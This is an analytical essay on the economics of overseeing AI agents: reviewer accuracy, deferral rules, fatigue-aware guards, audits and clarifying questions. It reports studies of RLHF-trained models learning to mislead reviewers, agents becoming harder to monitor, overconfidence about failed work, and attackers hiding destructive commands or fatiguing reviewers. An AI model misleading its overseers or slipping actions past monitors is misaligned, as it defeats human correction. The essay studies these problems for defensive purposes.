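Suppose an agent errs in 2% of cases, as Astra did. Its reviewer objects to 60% of its wrong answers, which is the catch rate d, and to 10% of its right ones, which is the false-alarm rate f. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are wrong and the reviewer objects to 120 of them. Another 9,800 are right, and the reviewer objects to 980. Of the 1,100 objections, only 120, or about 11%, are correct. In general, when the agent's error rate is p, the share of correct objections is

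p·d/(p·d + (1 − p)·f)

If the reviewer's answer replaces the agent's after each objection, 80 missed errors remain and 980 right answers become wrong. The error rate rises from 2% to 10.6%, even if the reviewer corrects every error they catch. The table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the agent:

| Agent's error rate | Share of objections that are right | Error rate if the reviewer always wins |
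|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72% | 19% |
| 10% | 40% | 13% |
| 2% | 11% | 10.6% |
| 0.2% | 1.2% | 10.1% |

This reviewer improves the work of the agent that errs 30% of the time and harms the work of the other three. If a wrongly changed answer does as much harm as an uncorrected error, and review takes no time, the break-even formula from the first section reduces to f/(d + f), which is 14.3% here. Below that error rate, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct.

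Better reviewers lower the turning point, but a reviewer must be very good to be worth following against a strong agent. If the agent errs in 2% of cases, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors can object to only about 1.2% of right answers before following the objections adds more errors than it removes. Even for a reviewer who caught every error, the limit would be about 2%. Near this point, cutting false alarms matters far more than catching a few more errors, because the agent gives 49 right answers for each wrong one.

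This could be the strongest argument that checkpoints are pure overhead, but it applies only when the reviewer objects as often as in the example and makes the final decision.

### When an objection still helps

An objection can be useful even if it is usually wrong. In the example, 11% of the 1,100 disputed answers are wrong, compared with 0.9% of the other 8,900. Someone who rechecks only the disputed answers examines a ninth of the work and could fix 60% of the errors.

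Suppose a second reviewer settles each dispute correctly 95% of the time. They correct 114 of the 120 errors but change 49 right answers to wrong ones. Those 49, the 6 errors they miss and the 80 that drew no objection make 135 wrong answers, or 1.35% instead of 2%. If each second review takes ten minutes and costs $15, the net cost is about $250 per error avoided, on top of the first review. The process reduces errors only if the second reviewer is right in more than 89% of disputes. That may be hard, because people probably disagree most often about the hardest cases.

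The physics benchmark benefited from this kind of second look. The original answer key was wrong more often than Astra, but comparing the two led the experts back to the problems that one of the two had gotten wrong. If the researchers had counted every mismatch as Astra's error, they would have underestimated the agent and left the errors in the key.

An objection is much easier to settle when the reviewer gives a reason. Two weaker agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used formulas for five dimensions on the four-dimensional black-hole problem. The next person can check the formula if a reviewer points to it, but has to redo the calculation if the reviewer says only that the answer looks wrong.

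Reviewers should also get more weight when they know something the agent doesn't. A physician, for example, may learn from a relative that the patient stopped taking a drug. The formula still applies, but the reviewer may have a high catch rate and almost no false alarms for errors of this kind, which an overall comparison of accuracy would not show.

A mistaken objection does less harm when it only pauses an action than when it replaces the agent's answer. If a prescription is held until someone phones the patient, a false alarm delays it by a few minutes. With 980 false alarms for every 120 correct objections, acting on objections makes sense when an error would do more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm. That is easily true of a dangerous prescription, but usually not of a disputed number in a physics calculation.

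In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors, including an objector who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the panel raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 72% to almost 87% on the complex cases. On the emergency cases, the model scored about 85% with or without the panel. The panel also chooses tests and tracks costs, so the gain can't be attributed to the objector alone.

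### What happened when people and AI decided together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people working together with an AI. On average, the combinations did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. They did better than the human alone when the human was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Combinations also did worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

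This fits the arithmetic, because when the AI is more accurate than the people reviewing it, they have to defer to it most of the time and overrule it only when it is wrong, and they can't reliably tell when that is. But the meta-analysis also found that people with AI usually did better than people alone. A hospital can therefore improve its doctors' decisions by giving them AI, even if the combination does no better than the AI alone.

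In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 on top of their usual resources. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The trial shows that the physicians failed to make good use of a stronger AI. It doesn't show how they would perform at a checkpoint, because they could consult the model as they liked and didn't have to review a finished answer from it.

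To measure the harm from overruling, researchers need each person's judgment before and after they see the AI's answer. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone, then reassessed them the same day after seeing a model's main diagnosis and five alternatives, with a warning that these could be wrong. This design can separate errors the physicians corrected from correct diagnoses they abandoned after seeing the model's answers. Without a group that reassesses the cases unaided, though, part of any improvement could come from thinking about the case again.

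Newer hospital studies test AI with real patients. When Google tested its diagnostic AI, AMIE, doctors supervised the conversations in real time. In Microsoft's planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, patients will get standard care and, if they consent, also talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will then compare the AI's recommendations with the doctors', which should show how often they disagree on ordinary patients. To find out whether review helps, researchers would also have to compare the AI's answers before and after a physician reviews them, and establish later which were right.

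### Whether the remaining errors are harder to see

All of this assumes that the reviewer's catch rate stays the same as the agent improves. OpenAI suggested otherwise in 2024, when it introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. It said that ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming more subtle and harder for human trainers to spot. OpenAI gave this as its reason for the project but did not measure it in the experiment.

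*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that LLM critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer that didn't exist. They contributed by rejecting false alarms, which matters most when nearly all the work is sound.

The physics results fit OpenAI's observation. Chandra and colleagues describe Opus's errors as subtle, whereas an expert would have easily spotted some of the weaker agents' mistakes. In one problem, Opus used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data the question specified. In another, it drew a wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges. But strong agents still make some mistakes that are easy to notice. Opus failed only four problems with web search, and on one of those it produced no valid answer.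 Without web search, Astra wrongly declared two solvable problems impossible.

Wrong code can also look right. The code in *Looks Fine to Me* had a hidden defect, and maintainers in METR's study rejected code that had passed its tests. But neither study tracked how reviewers' catch rates changed as agents improved.

Two different processes could lower the catch rate. Developers may remove the easy errors first, so that the hard ones make up a larger share of what is left. Or better agents may make new errors that are better disguised. In the following example, reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones:

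| Per 1,000 tasks | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Catch rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 80 | 20 | 76% | 24 |
| New agent, easy errors removed | 10 | 20 | 43% | 17 |
| New agent, some errors better disguised | 10 | 30 | 38% | 25 |

The two new agents have similar catch rates, but the one with better-disguised errors gets as many past reviewers as the old agent did. A falling catch rate therefore can't show which process caused it. To find out, a company would have to count the errors reviewers miss per 1,000 tasks, using planted errors or faults discovered later.

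The first process is to be expected, since developers can most easily fix the failures they notice. There is also experimental evidence for disguise. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training made the models better at convincing reviewers but not at the tasks. Reviewers had only a few minutes per answer, and the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming problems.

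When people decide which answers to reward, training rewards the errors they miss. When a program checks answers against known results, a persuasive mistake is not rewarded. Disguised errors should therefore be more common in work that can't be checked automatically, which is also where human review is most needed. Wen and colleagues used models that are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. More recently, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

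### Errors that agents share

A second AI may be able to check an answer for a few dollars, but it helps only if it doesn't repeat the first agent's mistakes. Suppose each is wrong in 2% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.04% of cases. If the second repeats the first's mistakes half the time, both will give the same wrong answer in 1% of cases, which is 25 times as many.

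Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found signs of such overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would predict. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

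In the physics tests, Astra with web search solved every problem that any other agent solved, so no other agent could have supplied the right answer where Astra was wrong. Differences in ability and difficulty could produce this pattern even if the agents shared no habits of thought, but either way, Opus couldn't be relied on to correct Astra. A weaker agent could still help by disagreeing, if someone else settled the dispute.

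Another option is to run the same agent again and compare its answers. Opus copied the wrong starting data when it had web search but not when it worked without it, so a comparison would probably have exposed that error. But both runs reached the same mistaken conclusion about the infinite series, so comparing them would have made that conclusion look more reliable than it was. To catch that mistake, someone would have to use a different test, such as computing more terms of the series.

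## Sending only selected actions to a reviewer with limited attention

A reviewer who errs more often than the agent overall may still be good at catching some kinds of error, so it can make sense to send them selected actions rather than all or none. The automatic check in Claude Code already does this, handing a decision back to the user only after repeated blocks. But each referral uses up some of the attention that later referrals will need, as Turan (2026) notes in *Oversight Has a Capacity*.

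### A guard for a reviewer who gets tired

Turan built a guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions need human review. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku, gives the rest a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard allows every action that scores below a chosen threshold and refers the others to a person.

Turan tested it on 125 hand-labelled actions, most of them deliberately difficult. Some looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages. Others hid a destructive command in encoded text. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, so about two-thirds were dangerous to some degree.

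Three reviewers then labelled the same actions, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. This statistic measures how much several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of rater pairs that agree on an action, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is complete and 0 when it is no better than chance. If chance alone produced 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 would mean pairs agreed on about 71% of actions. Turan concludes that many of these actions have no single correct label. But the reviewers were a language model playing three characters (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance), so some of the disagreement came from the characters Turan assigned. The pragmatic character called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe.

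Turan set a penalty of 1 for a needless referral, 5 for wrongly allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 for allowing one that should be blocked. With a reviewer who never tires, referring almost everything gave the lowest penalty. That result depends on the 50-to-1 ratio and on a test set full of dangerous actions, which are far rarer in ordinary work.

The best policy changed when Turan simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%.

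| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share referred at the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through at that threshold | Dangerous actions let through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the middle row, selective referral let through about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with 47 when the reviewer saw everything. The guard missed some dangerous actions, but the reviewer was less tired when checking the ones it referred.

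As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but even at the start they stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands. Saving reviewers' attention achieves much less when they miss most dangerous commands even while fresh.

Turan also simulated an attacker who buries one malicious action among routine ones to wear the reviewer out. When the guard referred 88% of routine actions, adding 50 of them gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it referred 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. These figures assume that the guard refers the malicious action, which becomes less likely as the threshold rises. Turan calls the second policy "load-aware", but its threshold, though chosen with fatigue in mind, stays fixed as the reviewer gets tired.

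### When to refer a single action

The theory behind such guards is much older than AI agents. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition program that may decline to answer. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of c, the program should refer a case whenever its chance of error exceeds c. At c = 0.2, it should answer only when its chance of being correct is more than 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program needs to determine only whether that chance is above the threshold, not its exact value.

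Chow's rule applies the break-even rate from the first section to each action separately, assuming a reviewer who never errs. A checkpoint that loses money when every action is reviewed can still be worthwhile for some of them. Suppose an agent errs in 1% of its actions, an error costs $20 and a review costs $0.25. The break-even rate is 1.25%, so reviewing 1,000 actions loses $50. But if nine of the ten expected errors fall among 100 recognizable actions, reviewing only those 100 gains $155.

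Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each referral, regardless of how accurate the person receiving it is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that the person may be even worse at the case than the program. In their example, a program that detects skin cancer is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send these to a doctor, but if the doctor recognizes them even less often, the program should decide despite its low confidence. In their alternative, called learning to defer, the program uses past decisions to learn which cases the person handles better, and refers those.

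*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed that when all errors are equally bad and referring a case carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer to a person exactly when they are at least as likely as the AI to be right. On the complex cases in Microsoft's diagnosis study, where the AI was right far more often than the physicians, this rule would refer far fewer cases than one based only on the AI's uncertainty. The AI also has to predict when a person's extra information will help, without seeing that information.

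Mozannar and Sontag train the program and the referral rule together, so the program can concentrate on cases the person handles badly. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, warn that such a program will do poorly when reviewers are away and it has to decide cases it never learned to handle. A company that expects to reduce its reviewers' hours has good reason to train the program and the referral rule separately.

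### When there isn't time for every referral

Some teams have more cases worth referring than they can review. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that when the share of cases referred is limited, the optimal rule has the same form as Chow's. The program refers cases whose expected loss is above a threshold, set to keep referrals within the limit.

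Their proof doesn't cover reviews of different lengths or reviewers who miss errors. To allow for both, a team can rank actions by the loss a reviewer would avert per minute, p·d·L/m. As before, p is the chance that the action is bad, d the catch rate and L the loss averted, and m is the number of minutes the review takes. Suppose an agent proposes five actions, the reviewer has ten minutes, and there are no false alarms:

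| Action | p | L | d | Minutes | Expected loss averted | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a help page | 30% | $20 | 0.9 | 2 | $5.40 | $2.70 |
| Upgrade a library in a test project | 10% | $500 | 0.5 | 5 | $25 | $5.00 |
| Change an obscure database setting | 5% | $10,000 | 0.1 | 6 | $50 | $8.33 |
| Change a billing rule | 2% | $10,000 | 0.6 | 6 | $120 | $20.00 |
| Delete old customer records | 1% | $30,000 | 0.8 | 4 | $240 | $60.00 |

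The reviewer should check the deletion and the billing rule, which together avert $360. A guard that refers the actions most likely to be wrong would choose the help page and the library, and avert about $30. Ranking by p·L doesn't account for how little the reviewer understands the database setting, so a guard that used it would choose that setting and the deletion, and avert $290.

At $90 an hour, a minute of review costs $1.50, so all five reviews would be worth doing if the reviewer had 23 minutes. If the agent then became ten times more reliable at everything, only the reviews of the deletion, worth $6 a minute, and the billing rule, worth $2 a minute, would still justify their cost. The time needed for worthwhile reviews would fall from 23 minutes to ten, and the time limit would no longer matter.

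An agent usually proposes actions one at a time, so the guard can't rank a whole day's work in advance. It can instead refer only actions whose value of review per minute of the reviewer's time meets a minimum, which it raises when referrals pile up and lowers when the reviewer is idle. Turan's guard uses only a risk score, and Turan leaves ranking by the value of review to future work.

Two earlier systems went further, though both used simulated people. Alves and colleagues divided fraud alerts among a program and nine simulated analysts, each with a limited workload, and cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a program that adjusts as the reviewer tires. It counts the cases it has sent to the person, whose simulated accuracy rises during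 a short warm-up and then declines. On image-classification tasks, it was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance when both referred the same share of cases.

### Estimating the cost of oversight from old records

Before deploying an agent, a company may want to know how much review the agent will need. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) estimates this from records of how employees did the work. The records are a multinational company's purchasing log, with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events, such as creating an order or recording an invoice.

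They describe each point in a case by the latest event, the type of item, the invoice rules, the amount of money and whether a person or a system acted. A step goes to a person if the log has fewer than 50 examples of that situation, if the amounts are large, or if the next step is hard to predict. They measure unpredictability as entropy, in bits. Two bits is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely steps. The expected cost of a case is then

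cost = c_A·T + (c_H − c_A)·H

where T is the average number of steps, H is the average number that go to a person, and c_A and c_H are the costs of an automatic step and a human one.

Pal and Bhattacharya built a simple simulated agent from the first 80% of cases, which always takes the step that was most common in the same situation. They tested it on the remaining 20%:

| Entropy allowed without review | Human decisions per case | Cases with no wrong automatic step | Cases with no wrong step and no human decision |
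|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% | 23.1% |

Moving from the loosest rule to the strictest adds 1.12 human decisions per case and raises the share of correct cases by 10.4 percentage points. If a human decision costs $3 more than an automatic one, each additional correct case costs about $32. A company can compare that with the cost of a faulty purchase.

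A few common situations determined much of the workload. When the researchers raised the limit on unpredictability from 1.5 to 2 bits, 33 situations no longer needed review for that reason. These situations made up only 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases included at least one. Better performance on them would spare reviewers far more work than the same improvement on rare situations.

The method predicted the simulated agent's accuracy per step to within about four percentage points, but underestimated the share of correct cases by up to ten points. It also counts any departure from what employees did as an error, even if the agent's choice was just as good, and assumes that people are always right. A modern language model would probably need less help than this agent, which only copies the most common step. The log is therefore more useful for finding where a process is hard to predict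 than for forecasting the final cost.

### How much an agent gained from occasional help

An agent can also ask for help itself. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system in which the user can edit the plan, take over the browser and answer questions. Its developers label each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. The system always asks the user before an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and never before one that is never irreversible, such as scrolling. For actions that are sometimes irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

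The researchers tested how much help from a simulated user improved an agent's accuracy on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, calculations and reading files. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered 30.3% correctly alone. It reached 51.9% when the simulated user had background information about each question, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. It reached 42.6% when the simulated user had no such information but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini, and it asked for help in 4.3% of those tasks.

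These figures understate how often the simulated user helped. It also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer when the agent gave none. In the first experiment, it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, and its background information often contained the correct answer. Up to 18 of the 21.6 points gained could therefore have come from the simulated user answering the question itself. Both helpers were language models, so the experiment doesn't measure what people would contribute or how much effort it would take them.

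Better agents also reduced the need for help. By July 2025, the strongest autonomous systems scored about 80% on GAIA's separate test set, well above what the GPT-4o agent achieved with assistance. Mozannar and colleagues argue that people will remain useful for resolving ambiguities. In their study with 12 real users, several saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but participants wanted to approve payments.

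### Errors the agent is sure about

Magentic-UI asks for help when it gets stuck, so it doesn't ask when it is confidently wrong. The same weakness affects any guard that relies on an agent's estimate of its own success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then had another copy of each model review the result. The reviewing copies of GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but the true success rate was 35%. Across the three models, the reviewing copies gave 72% of the failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success. A guard that sent a human only the attempts rated below 70% would have missed those failures.

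A standard statistical correction cut the typical gap between GPT-5.2-Codex's stated and actual success rates from 42 percentage points to one. But it lowers all the model's high estimates together and leaves their order unchanged. When one successful and one failed attempt are picked at random, the model was more confident about the successful one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correction therefore wouldn't help a reviewer with time for ten attempts choose which ones to check.

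Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking it whether the work was correct, reduced the share of failures that it rated with high confidence from 72% to 45%. It also more than doubled the cost for GPT-5.2-Codex, to $0.52 per task, and lowered that model's confidence in good and bad work about equally. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lost more confidence in bad work than in good work, though the differences could be due to chance. All three models are old, and newer ones may judge their own work better.

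Training can improve the estimates too. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of a task, not just whether the current step was correct. In a simulated household, the gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, but found it harder to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent could help decide before a run whether to involve a person, but would be less useful for choosing when to interrupt the run.

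Agents also differ in how readily they ask for review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them act on it or refer it. GPT-5-mini tended to act once the likely accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano usually referred the prediction until the figure reached about 91%. A company that switches models could therefore overload its reviewers or leave them with almost nothing to review, even if the two models are equally accurate.

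DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained another model to compare the costs explicitly. When given the accuracy, it chose correctly in essentially every case. When the accuracy was missing, it made up a figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time. A trained model can easily follow Chow's rule but has difficulty estimating the chance of error.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold is not optimal when those estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For an agent, this could mean stricter limits for deletions than for edits, depending on how inaccurate its confidence has been for each. Unfamiliar situations need a different safeguard. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe filters that compare a new case with the training data and refer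 it if it is too different, without using the model's confidence. Pal and Bhattacharya's minimum of 50 earlier examples works similarly.

### Random audits and the loss of ordinary cases

None of these remedies finds an error that looks familiar and the agent is sure about. The simplest way to learn how many exist is to send reviewers a random sample of the actions the guard would have allowed. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a week and the guard refers 500, of which 50 are bad. Another 19 bad actions are among the 9,500 it allows. If reviewers also check a random 190 (2%) of the allowed actions, they will find a bad one about every two or three weeks. Each one they find represents about 50 among the 9,500.

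Like Utah's sampling, these audits prevent very few errors but can reveal faults that reviewers can't find in the referred cases, though a precise estimate takes a large sample. They also increase the number of reviews by 38%. A team can add fewer reviews by auditing high-stakes actions more often than low-stakes ones, as long as it weights the results accordingly.

Audits also show reviewers what ordinary work looks like. Without them, the reviewer in this example sees only referrals, 10% of which are bad, though the agent's overall error rate is about 0.7%. The reviewer may come to distrust sound actions or forget what normal ones look like. Filtering could also help, since the research on visual search suggests that people catch more errors when errors are common. But in Yan's experiment, people who saw mainly suspicious requests did no better than those who saw everything. The groups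 also differed in other ways, so the effect of filtering alone remains uncertain.

If the audited actions look the same as the referrals, reviewers can't assume that every request is suspicious, or approve the ones they know to be routine without checking them. But reviewing routine actions also takes attention. Turan's and Zhang's simulations treat every review as equally tiring, though ten difficult referrals may exhaust someone more than 30 routine ones. Turan proposes measuring this with real reviewers, which would help teams decide how many actions to refer in a day.

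## Plan approval and clarifying questions

In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action. Guards and audits rely on people to catch an agent's mistakes, while plan approval and clarifying questions also let people tell the agent what they want.

### Why users reject plans more often

Users can judge a plan by comparing it with their own goal, which they know better than the agent does, whereas to judge a shell command they have to work out what it would do. A plan also covers a whole task, so users see far fewer plans than permission requests and have less reason to tire of them. Rejecting a plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't built anything yet. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, Claude Code's Plan Mode moves oversight from single steps to the overall strategy, where users most want to exercise judgment.

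The 39% suggests that many users read the plans, but it doesn't show whether their decisions improve the results. Anthropic didn't publish the outcomes of approved and rejected plans. Some users may have rejected a sound plan, changed their minds about the task, or only wanted to add a detail. Plans may also need changes more often than commands do, in which case an equally careful reader would reject more of them.

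Some indirect evidence suggests that good direction matters. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a model rated how well each user knew the subject of the task. After adjusting for differences such as the type and value of the work, novices reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28 to 33%. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice. But the model rated expertise partly by how precisely users worded their instructions, and it judged success from the same transcripts, so the two ratings may not be independent.

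### Why a perfect agent would still need to ask

Plan approval and clarifying questions address both p, the chance of a bad action, and q, the chance that the agent has wrongly guessed what the user wants. Suppose a shop wants to refund only cancellations that a manager has approved but leaves this out of its request. An agent that writes flawless code may still build the wrong refund system. Better execution lowers p, but q falls only if the agent can work out the missing detail from the request, the files or its knowledge of the user.

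*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when different kinds of information are missing. The study ran five models on 48 tasks, using four different harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context. When the instructions left out a rule about what the agent was allowed to do, agents completed 77.5% of runs, slightly more than the 77.0% they completed with full instructions. Every completed run broke the missing rule. These violations don't show a lack of skill, since the agents had never seen the rule, but an organization that tracked only completed tasks would have missed them.

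Users sometimes don't know all their requirements at the start. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) cites research on real coding sessions in which developers often began with a short, vague request and corrected or extended it when they saw the agent's changes. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the conversations behind 100 software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. Clients may have known some of the later ones from the start, but questions asked on the first day can't uncover requirements the client hasn't thought of yet.

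### What happens when instructions leave out details

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 real software issues and on shorter versions, written by a model, that left out details such as error messages. Agents got the full issue, the short version alone, or the short version and a simulated user who knew the full issue. The researchers required agents with a simulated user to ask questions, because otherwise they almost never did. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

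Several experiments in 2026 used newer models and longer tasks. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured details in existing benchmarks and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Li and colleagues turned the Upwork jobs into tasks with a simulated client and counted a single attempt.

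| Tasks | Model | Full instructions | Details missing | Details missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software projects (Li and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 6% | 49% |
| Work with online tools (Pu and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Software repairs (Pu and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Software repairs (Pu and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |
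| Database queries (Trinh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | near 0% | 39% |
| Software repairs (Trinh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | near 0% | 9% |

The "details missing" column depends heavily on what the researchers removed. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could rarely solve by guessing, whereas Pu and colleagues removed some details that agents could infer. In the Upwork tasks, some agents may have failed only because they didn't know which input and output formats the tests required. GPT-5.6 Luna met 37.5% of the individual requirements without asking the client anything. None of these figures measures how often real requests leave out something essential.

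Clarifying questions helped in most rows but usually recovered only part of the loss. One reason is that agents stopped asking too soon. In the Upwork tasks, they typically ended the conversation after the client had fully explained only a third to a half of the hidden requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, completed 67% of the projects.

### How well agents know when to ask

When Pu and colleagues tested agents on software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in 11% of attempts and solved no more tasks by asking. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and solved 22 percentage points more of the tasks. Researchers also count unnecessary questions, because an agent that asks about everything would be a burden.

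Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a mix of full and shortened issues. When told only that it could ask if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened issues. When told that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask about 18% of them and asked needlessly about 3% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the prompt. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. In their software tasks, the figures were 35% and 26%.

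Agents seem least likely to ask about missing rules. Huang and colleagues estimated that if agents had received full instructions whenever they asked for information, success would have risen by 24 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 points when a rule was missing. An agent that doesn't know about a rule can finish the job without noticing a gap, while one without a goal gets stuck. How often agents asked also depended on the harness. They asked in 27% of runs with one harness, compared with 9 to 11% with the other three.

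Developers can train agents to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic does this by putting Claude in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. In use, Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often on complex tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that people oversee 67% of actions on complex tasks and 87% on simple ones, so the agent's own questions matter more on complex tasks. These rates don't show whether Claude asks the right questions. In *CLEAT* (2026), another trained agent correctly judged whether a question was needed for about 84% of instructions.

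### When a question is worth its cost

Pu and colleagues argue that an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of interrupting someone, waiting for a reply and wearing out the user's patience. In its simplest form, the rule is to ask when

q·R > c

where q is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, R is the cost of redoing the work that depends on it, and c is the cost of the question. The agent's own error rate doesn't appear in the rule.

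Suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's time, which costs $3 at $90 an hour, and each hour of wasted work costs $30, as in the square-root example. Redoing a ten-minute run costs $5, so the agent should ask only if its guess is more than 60% likely to be wrong. If it has two equally plausible options, it should pick one and let the user correct it. Redoing a run of two full days costs $1,440, so the threshold falls to about 0.2%. An agent that is 99% sure should still ask, because guessing costs $14.40 on average.

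Delay can change whether a question is worth asking. If the agent has a question at night and waits eight hours for a reply, and each hour of delay costs $30, the question costs $243 instead of $3. The threshold for the two-day run then rises to 17%. It is therefore better for the agent to ask before the user leaves, or to work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

The rule also requires the agent to notice that it is guessing. A plan can reveal assumptions that the agent mistook for facts. Suppose a two-day plan rests on ten such assumptions, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 9.6%, and the expected cost of redoing the work is $138. Having the user read the plan for five minutes costs $7.50, which is worthwhile if the user would spot the mistake at least 6% of the time.

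Reading a plan is harder to justify for short tasks. Even if every plan that Claude Code's users rejected would have led to a wasted ten-minute run, reviewing would save an average of only $1.95 per plan, which pays for 78 seconds of reading.

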